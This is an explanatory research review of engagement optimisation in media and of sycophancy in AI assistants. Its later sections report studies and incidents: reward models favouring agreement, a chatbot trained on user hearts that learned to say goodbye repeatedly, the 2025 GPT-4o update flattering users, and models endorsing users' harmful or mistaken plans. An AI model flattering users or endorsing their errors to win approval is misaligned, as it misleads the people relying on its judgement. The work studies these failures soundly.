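This is good evidence that measuring clicks alters headlines, but weak evidence of harm, because nobody measured what readers got from the stories. A grim headline may do some good if it brings more people to a worthwhile video about sexual assault in the army. By Arendt's test, the headline is a different piece of writing and the video is intact.

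There are also signs of correction. Upworthy's later stories had lower click rates, and Robertson and colleagues take this to mean that the headlines worked best while the style was new. Facebook, which supplied much of the traffic for such sites, also changed its ranking in response to them. These corrections by readers and Facebook took effect only after the style had spread to other publishers.

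### What people click and what they say they want

A feed is a stream of posts or videos ranked for each user. Its algorithm predicts how the user will respond to each post and puts those with the highest predicted response at the top. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for two minutes.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and reported how each tweet made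 them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference, and more hostile to political opponents by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side. Readers rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

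The results weren't all bad, as the ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling. But the comparison is unusually fair to the algorithm because both sets of tweets depended on the accounts a person had chosen to follow, so those choices can't explain the whole difference.

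The mismatch may arise partly because people engage with posts to object to them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the basic values that 715 American users of X reported, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement), posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30, but the algorithm's selection of which of those posts to promote scored −0.15. The opposition was much stronger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the score for Republicans was slightly positive.

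People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran against their values on average. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's ranking formula has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to an infuriating post may therefore be shown more of them. Epstein and colleagues present this as a likely explanation that still needs a direct test, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people.

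A company could try to fix the problem by ranking posts on what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, the ten that the person most wanted. Anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the ranking dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility fell because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A larger pool of tweets might have contained civil posts from opponents. Still, the result is a warning about replacing engagement with approval, because the calmer feed also agreed with its reader more.

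All of this concerns selection among posts that other people have written. Ranking alters the posts themselves only if the people who write them change what they write in order to rank well. They have a reason to do so. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared. But this correlation between content and sharing doesn't show how much anyone's writing has changed.

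### How more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be the right choice.

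Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed user who has both considered wishes and faster-acting impulses. After each item, the user goes straight to the next one on impulse with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the user decides deliberately whether to stay. There is also a probability q, after each item, that the user still has a real interest in more. While that interest lasts, each item is worth v on average. Afterwards, items are worth nothing. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item throughout.

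A session thus has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. In the second, the user has had enough but impulse keeps the session going for p/(1 − p) more items on average, at a loss of W each. Adding the parts gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit of a visit falls below zero, the user stays away altogether.

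With v = 2 and W = 1, the table shows what happens when a platform starts with a feed that has no pull on impulse and changes it in different ways.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last two rows, people view 20 items on average, but one feed has doubled their benefit and the other has eliminated it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which feed it has built. If it makes the feed any more moreish than in the third row, users suddenly quit, and the platform sees steady success followed by a collapse it can't explain.

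Most changes probably affect several things at once. Suppose each item's value also rises from 2 towards 3 as the feed becomes more moreish, because gripping videos are often enjoyable too. Benefit then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when people view about 12 items a session. After that it falls as viewing keeps growing, and it reaches zero again at more than 29 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit up to the peak but a bad one after it.

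The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but it wrongly assumes that whatever people do is what they want. It would make the same mistake without advertisers, so the gap premise is different from a complaint about greed. Spence and Owen's gap appears when a channel adds up an audience of different people. The gap in this model exists within a single person, so tailoring the product to that person doesn't remove it.

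The model also exposes a weakness in the fourth premise, because Kleinberg's user notices the change but doesn't prefer the altered feed. The user correctly expects to waste half the session and regrets it, but visits anyway because the other half is still worth having. Correction comes only when the user leaves, which doesn't happen until all the benefit the feed once offered is gone.

The mathematics can't show how common such feeds are. It also rests on the philosophical assumption that what people want on reflection is what they really want, but some people who planned to read one article and ended up reading six are glad they did.

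### The newspapers that improved

The American press is the strongest counterexample. For much of the nineteenth century, politicians funded newspapers and used them for publicity. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2004) found that newspapers became more informative and less partisan between 1870 and 1920, while their circulation grew considerably. Independent papers rose from 11% of urban dailies in 1870 to 62% in 1920. They argue that the cause was commercial, as new technology made the industry larger in scale and more competitive.

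Gentzkow and colleagues also compared newspaper coverage of two national scandals. In the Crédit Mobilier affair of the early 1870s, congressmen had received cheap shares in a railway construction company. In the Teapot Dome affair of the 1920s, the interior secretary had taken bribes for oil leases. The later coverage was much less biased and used less charged language. Two scandals are a small sample, and writing styles change over fifty years for many reasons, but the change in content fits the change in the papers' ownership and income. They also suggest, only as a reasonable hypothesis, that better reporting helped to reduce corruption.

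A newspaper funded by a political party has to please that party, while one funded by sales and advertising gains from readers of every party and loses some of them whenever it slants a story. In a hypothetical town with 10,000 readers, half from each party, a partisan paper might sell 5,000 copies and a neutral one 10,000. Cheaper printing makes the additional 5,000 copies more profitable to sell.

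By Steiner's arithmetic, competition could also push papers back towards partisanship. If two neutral papers share the town, a third neutral paper would attract about 3,300 readers, while a partisan paper could take all 5,000 on its own side if they prefer slanted news. Competition for readers favours neutral reporting when there are few titles or when readers want accuracy, and it may favour slant when there are many titles and readers want their opinions confirmed. Even the earlier improvement was uneven, because the same decades produced the "yellow press" of the 1890s, which sold papers with lurid crime stories and exaggerated news.

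This history complicates any general claim that commerce corrupts content. Critics can always fault a commercial product by comparing it with an ideal one, but in 1870 the realistic alternative to a newspaper that competed for readers was one that served a politician.

### Switching the feed off and on

Experiments on feeds have also failed to find the large harms some people expected. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. The research review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* similarly concludes that online echo chambers are smaller than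 commonly assumed and smaller than offline ones.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the Meta result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Some participants therefore had to switch the algorithm off, as in the Meta study, while others had to switch it on.

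Switching the ranked feed on changed people's political views, but switching it off had no significant effect. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift.

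The asymmetry has a plausible cause. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. These users would still be following the accounts if they later returned to a chronological feed, so an experiment that only switches the algorithm off would miss effects that had already happened.

Neither switch changed how participants felt about the opposing party, which party they supported or how satisfied they were with life. Gauthier and colleagues also describe a separate experiment in which moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's feed did change feelings about the other party. Changing the prominence of one kind of post may have a clearer effect than replacing the whole feed.

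A shift towards conservative opinions is neither a harm nor a benefit in itself. The result on life satisfaction is closer to a benefit, and is evidence against the idea that seven weeks of a ranked feed makes people noticeably unhappier. But all of these experiments changed the feed of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before. Milli and colleagues point out that this design can't detect harm from writers changing what they post, because both groups read posts by the same writers.

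### When chasing an audience helps

American newspapers and Italian television both expanded by winning mass audiences, but the newspapers seem to have served their public better. The difference lies in how they attracted more people. For a newspaper in 1900, an effective way was to report the facts and stop insulting half the town. For the Italian broadcaster Mediaset, it was to add another soap opera or cartoon. Chasing an audience improves a product when the easiest way to raise the measured response also benefits the audience, and distorts it otherwise.

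Which of these holds depends partly on how soon people can judge what they have received. A reader who buys two newspapers can compare their accounts of a scandal the next morning. A parent in 1985 could see that a child enjoyed the cartoons, but couldn't see a loss of numeracy that researchers would measure in 2012. Producers have little commercial reason to improve a quality their audience can't see in time to reward.

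The choice of measure also matters. On X, likes followed people's values more closely than replies did, so a company that wanted to serve those values would do better to count likes. A measure can be sound for years and fail once someone optimizes hard for it, as in Kleinberg's third case, where engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. Even if popular programmes were usually good in the past, the next increase in popularity may not come from making them better.

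Finally, it matters whether people can refuse the part of a service that doesn't benefit them without losing the rest. An Italian household with Mediaset could still watch the news on RAI. Someone who can switch off autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, can watch the videos they came for and skip the others. If their only alternative is to delete the account, they may put up with a lot of wasted time before they do.

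## How user approval shapes an assistant

The example of broadcasters and publishers strongly supports the selection premise. If the premise also holds for AI assistants, those trained on user approval will come to offer whatever wins approval.

### Where approval enters

The oldest source of approval data is paid raters, whose comparisons train the reward model. Companies can also collect reactions from users, who click a thumb or heart icon. Paid raters follow the developer's guidelines and have no stake in the answer, while users may have a personal stake, as when they ask for advice about their own marriage.

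User approval also helps decide which model gets released. OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which it gives promising versions to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Public leaderboards also compare models from rival companies. On the Chatbot Arena website, anyone can vote between two replies, usually from different models, and the votes produce a ranking. A developer who releases whichever version wins these comparisons selects for approval as surely as one who trains on clicks, but more coarsely, because there are only a few versions to choose from.

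Many assistants also have personal memory, meaning they keep a profile of the user or notes from earlier chats and attach them to new requests. This memory records what the user believes and likes, which may be unrelated to whether the user approved of a reply. An assistant that already tends to agree with users then has more of their views to agree with.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

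To turn raters' choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each reply a reward, r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one by 55 to 45, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

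Training then raises the probability of high-reward replies, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, and β is the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the less the reward can change how the assistant originally behaved. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those it learned from. Without the penalty, an assistant might also give the same few high-scoring answers to everything.

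When there are only two possible replies, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(gap ÷ β). With a gap of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that began at even odds agrees about 88% of the time after training. At β = 0.05, it agrees about 98% of the time. The table also includes models that started out less agreeable.

| Agreed before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
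|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

The raters in this example are close to indifferent, but the assistant in the top right corner almost always agrees. Upworthy's editors could get a similar effect by always keeping the winning headline, however narrowly it won. The process amplifies a slight preference for corrections just as strongly. If raters preferred the correction by 55 to 45, the model that began at even odds would agree only 12% of the time at β = 0.1.

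The example assumes that there are only two replies, that the reward model matches the raters' preference exactly, that training reaches the ideal result, and that nothing else is rewarded. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the developer also rewards correctness, which gives the correcting reply an advantage of 0.30. The net gap is then 0.10 in favour of correction, and at β = 0.1 the model that began at even odds agrees 27% of the time. If the developer then halves the weight on correctness, agreement rises to 62%, although the raters' preference has not changed.

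### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether real raters prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. They took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants and had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6%, so a 55 to 45 split in favor of replies that match the user's beliefs is plausible.

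Training on such preferences had mixed results. In one test, users asked about a famous poem but credited it to the wrong poet. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated the mistake less often. But this kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training with that reward model.

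Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, help to explain why results vary. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference tuning.) They prove that, under weak training pressure, sycophancy rises if replies that endorse the user's mistake earn a higher average reward than replies that correct it. Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing reply beats nine out of ten corrections by 55 to 45 each, but loses to the tenth by 95 to 5. The corrections then have the higher average reward, because the tenth raises their average by more than the nine narrow losses lower it.

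Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement over correction. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published test set, in versions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Optimising for approval by choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions but reduced it on the rest, which were the majority.

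These studies mostly concern agreement with mistakes, but people also like agreement when they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each reply went along with it. The model matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. They applied it to three collections of human preferences: Anthropic's data, in which crowdworkers played users; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries and aims to capture diverse values.

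| Compared with the rejected reply, the preferred one was | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' general preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is deserved. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost in all three collections, by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the agreeable reply won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, and lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Raters don't all reward flattery, but visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, rewarded it heavily on questions where an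 honest answer might hurt.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies, since that person is likely to share the mistake. This could explain the Chatbot Arena result, but the result does not establish it, because the three collections also differ in topics and instructions. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are especially risky training data, because they always come from the person who asked.

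### Training on hearts

Meta has tried training on users' reactions directly. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply, and about one message in a thousand receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

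The team then trained three versions of the same assistant that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each version then answered at least a million requests from real users.

The second version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without hearts, and the third received 28% more, a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the second and 16% in the third. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

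This is the cleanest evidence that the selection premise applies to assistants, since approval was the only thing that varied. The assistant also changed in a way nobody intended. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% before training on hearts to 2.8% in the third version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

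A television channel that sold viewing time would never choose a programme because it made people switch off. Training an assistant for approval can therefore lead to different behaviour from training it for engagement, even though Han and colleagues chose hearts as their measure of approval partly because users who gave them were more likely to keep using the product.

The experiment provides less evidence about sycophancy, because an assistant can be cheerful without endorsing a bad plan. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a pleasant falsehood could have scored well, with only the helpfulness reward to counter it.

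### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows what can happen when user approval influences both training and release. OpenAI has explained much of the episode itself. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

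OpenAI had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Engineers produced many candidate versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

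Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

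The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

Users in the A/B tests had liked HH, but the public turned against it within a weekend, possibly because the test users were reacting only to their own conversations. A compliment may not look excessive to the person receiving it. After the release, people could see the compliments others were getting. For example, when a user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

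Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees who examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its published explanation, OpenAI also blamed changes involving memory and fresher data. The two explanations are compatible because a modest preference for flattery can have a large effect once the signals opposing it weaken, as in the example with the halved weight on correctness.

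After public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the most crudely sycophantic version, the company went back to one from late March, known internally as GG. That version was milder but still sycophantic, and it stayed in place for months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, but the company did not want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

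OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. In August it released GPT-5, which cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat. Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI now lets customers choose a "friendly" personality. The company says it tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but the A/B tests of HH showed that flattery can also raise them.

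### Causes other than approval

Some sycophancy appears before any preference tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on every copy. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user argues against it, the second how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, and the third how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts doubtful premises when giving personal advice. Averaging their results over the three models gives these rates of sycophancy:

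| Test | After pretraining | After example replies | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Goes along with users in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Sycophancy in personal advice increased sharply when the models learned from example replies. Preference tuning raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In all three models, the four datasets with the strongest effect consisted of example replies. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices of training data may therefore contribute more to sycophancy than raters' preferences do.

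These results seriously challenge the simple story that approval makes assistants sycophantic, but they don't rule out approval as an earlier influence. If models that had already been through preference tuning wrote some of the example replies, a new model could learn flattery from those replies, and a comparison of stages would attribute it to the examples alone. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the results may not carry over to a large commercial assistant trained on its own users' clicks.

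Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 copies of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included a claim about the answer, every pretrained model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Models could easily learn from ordinary text to give weight to what a speaker says, and more weight to what an expert says.

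When a user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training changed its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. Yang's pretrained models abandoned correct answers far more readily, but they faced a series of increasingly elaborate arguments, some with citations, instead of a bare objection.

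Yao and colleagues also identify a reason why earlier studies disagree. Most of them count how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how far the user's claim moves the model and on how confident the model was to begin with. If a claim shifts the odds fivefold towards a wrong answer in two models, one that favoured the right answer by 3 to 1 will switch, while one that favoured it by 20 to 1 will not. Further training tends to make models more confident, so they can change their answers less often even when users' claims influence them just as much.

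Developers can replace human raters with a language model that grades replies against written criteria, and those criteria may also cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make such a grader favour sycophancy, and had a model write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony gave credit to replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then trained one small model with these criteria and another with criteria that favoured the opposite value.

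Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% after training for the chosen values and 36.9% after training for their opposites. The difference is modest, even though the researchers had picked the values to produce a difference. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Still, the grading did not use anyone's approval, so well-meant criteria can produce some sycophancy on their own. OpenAI's experience suggests that instructions also affect sycophancy, since the company reported that changing the system prompt removed much of the problem before it replaced the model.

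Information about the user can have a larger effect, without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the invented user came directly before the message, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The effect shrank when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message. Because the messages were designed to tempt the models, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often memory causes sycophancy in everyday use.

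Finally, raters may reward a sycophantic reply because they believe it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that persuasively endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers had not written the request, so their pride was not at stake, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

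An honest mistake of this kind still enters training as approval, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish it from a taste for flattery. The difference matters because better-informed raters could catch factual errors but would still enjoy praise.

Approval is therefore one of several causes of sycophancy, and how much it contributes probably varies a good deal between assistants. Han and colleagues varied the weight of users' approval but mainly observed changes in tone, while Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy without isolating the effect of users' clicks. To estimate that effect directly, a developer would have to train two copies of a commercial assistant, one with the clicks and one without, and compare how often each endorses a user's mistakes.

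## What sycophancy is and what it distorts

An assistant that agrees with a user that Nice is the capital of France has clearly endorsed a mistake. Such an endorsement is harder to identify when the user asks whether it was wrong to leave a sibling off a party guest list, because no reference book has the answer. People ask assistants many such questions, so testing the gap, alteration and "no correction" premises on assistants requires a definition of sycophancy that covers them.

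### A changed judgement and excess praise

An assistant can be sycophantic by shifting its judgement towards the user's opinion without a good reason. For example, a model might judge a poem weak when nobody has expressed a view, but excellent when the user mentions liking it. An assistant can also be sycophantic by praising excessively while its judgement stays the same, as when it calls the poem weak but tells the poet that they have a rare gift. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT research group that similarly distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, which changes the answer, from "verbal" sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone.

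Researchers can test whether a user's opinion changes a model's judgement by asking the same question with and without that opinion. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy on moral questions as movement from a model's baseline judgement towards the user's. But a model that calls every poem excellent would pass this test, because its judgement never changes. To detect that kind of sycophancy, someone has to judge how good the poems are.

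Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition with three conditions, all of which a sycophantic reply must meet:

1. The user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, openly or by implication.
2. The reply moves towards it.
3. The movement costs accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user should have had.

The third condition is met if a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. A reply can meet it without containing a false statement, for example by building on a doubtful premise, offering misleading reassurance, or abandoning a position under pressure when the user has given no new evidence.

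In one test by Cheng and colleagues, a user planned to keep someone who wanted a video call waiting indefinitely, without explaining why. Google's Gemini warned that this was passive-aggressive and likely to damage the relationship. OpenAI's GPT-5 built on the user's premise, treating the plan as a reasonable boundary and suggesting ways to word it. Everything in GPT-5's reply may have been accurate, but it left out the main objection to the plan.

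The weakness of the third condition is that honest advisers disagree, especially about other people's families. Under this definition, researchers know what they have to show, but in many personal cases they won't be able to show it conclusively.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, trace the word "sycophant" to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal advantage, and point out that it still implies calculated insincerity. Applied to an assistant, however, the word describes only its replies and doesn't require the assistant to want anything.

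### Cases near the boundary

Agreement is justified when the user is right or corrects the assistant with better evidence. It is harder to judge when the user is right and the model would otherwise have been wrong. Suppose a model dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, the user confidently replies that it was 1066, and the model switches. An honest adviser would also have said 1066, so the reply does not meet Li's third condition and is not sycophantic. But if the model would have switched just as readily to 1068, it has a sycophantic tendency that happened to produce a correct answer. A single conversation can't reveal that tendency, so a fair test has to include both users who are right and users who are wrong.

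Personalisation changes an answer because the user's circumstances change what the right answer is. A retired person and a 25-year-old should get different advice about how much of their savings to keep in shares. Batzner and colleagues warn that a common test, which gives the model an invented user profile and checks whether its answers change, can mistake personalisation for sycophancy. Someone who says they are a cautious investor should probably get a safer portfolio, but their caution shouldn't change the model's estimate of how likely shares are to fall.

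Warmth towards a grieving user need not distort anything. If a man whose mother has just died writes that he should have visited more often, the assistant can tell him that his regret shows how much he loved her. Li and colleagues would count this as appropriate empathy. He might then ask whether she would have lived if he had taken her to hospital a day earlier. If she might have, telling him that it would have made no difference would be comforting but false. The assistant could instead say that going earlier might have helped and, if it is true, that he had no way of knowing how ill she was. Tact can affect the order and wording of the truths the assistant tells him, but it doesn't justify a false answer to a direct question.

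*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) showed that kindly worded corrections are the responses researchers are most likely to mistake for sycophancy. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, such as acknowledging the other person's reasons, hedging and finding common ground. A receptive speaker can disagree completely while using validation, indirectness and a positive tone, which studies of sycophancy often treat as warning signs.

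The researchers used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and had a language model rewrite each comment in more receptive language without changing the verdict. The rewritten comments kept the verdict in 98% of cases but scored much higher than the originals on common measures of sycophancy.

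In a further experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions. Liking a kind reply is clearly different from liking a favourable verdict. However, nobody checked whether posters did listen, and a correction could become so gentle that its recipient misses it.

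### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues made the largest of these measurements and published the final version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models: four commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven that anyone can download. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For the requests and the statements, another language model classified each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. For the forum posts, the models only had to classify the poster as in the wrong or not.

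The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view. Most readers would take this as a ratio, meaning that if humans endorsed 39% of actions, models would endorse about 58%.

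The detailed figures in the 2025 preprint show that the published figure is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed 39% of actions and the models endorsed 87% on average, ranging from 77% to 94%. The gap is 48 points, and the models' rate is more than twice the human rate. On the forum posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases and humans in 0%, so a ratio can't be calculated. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which is probably where the published figure comes from.

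The 39% and 87% exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, and those made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies. The counts that Cheng and colleagues give make it possible to put them back:

| Share of all replies to requests for advice | Humans | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly rejected the action | 19% | 3% |
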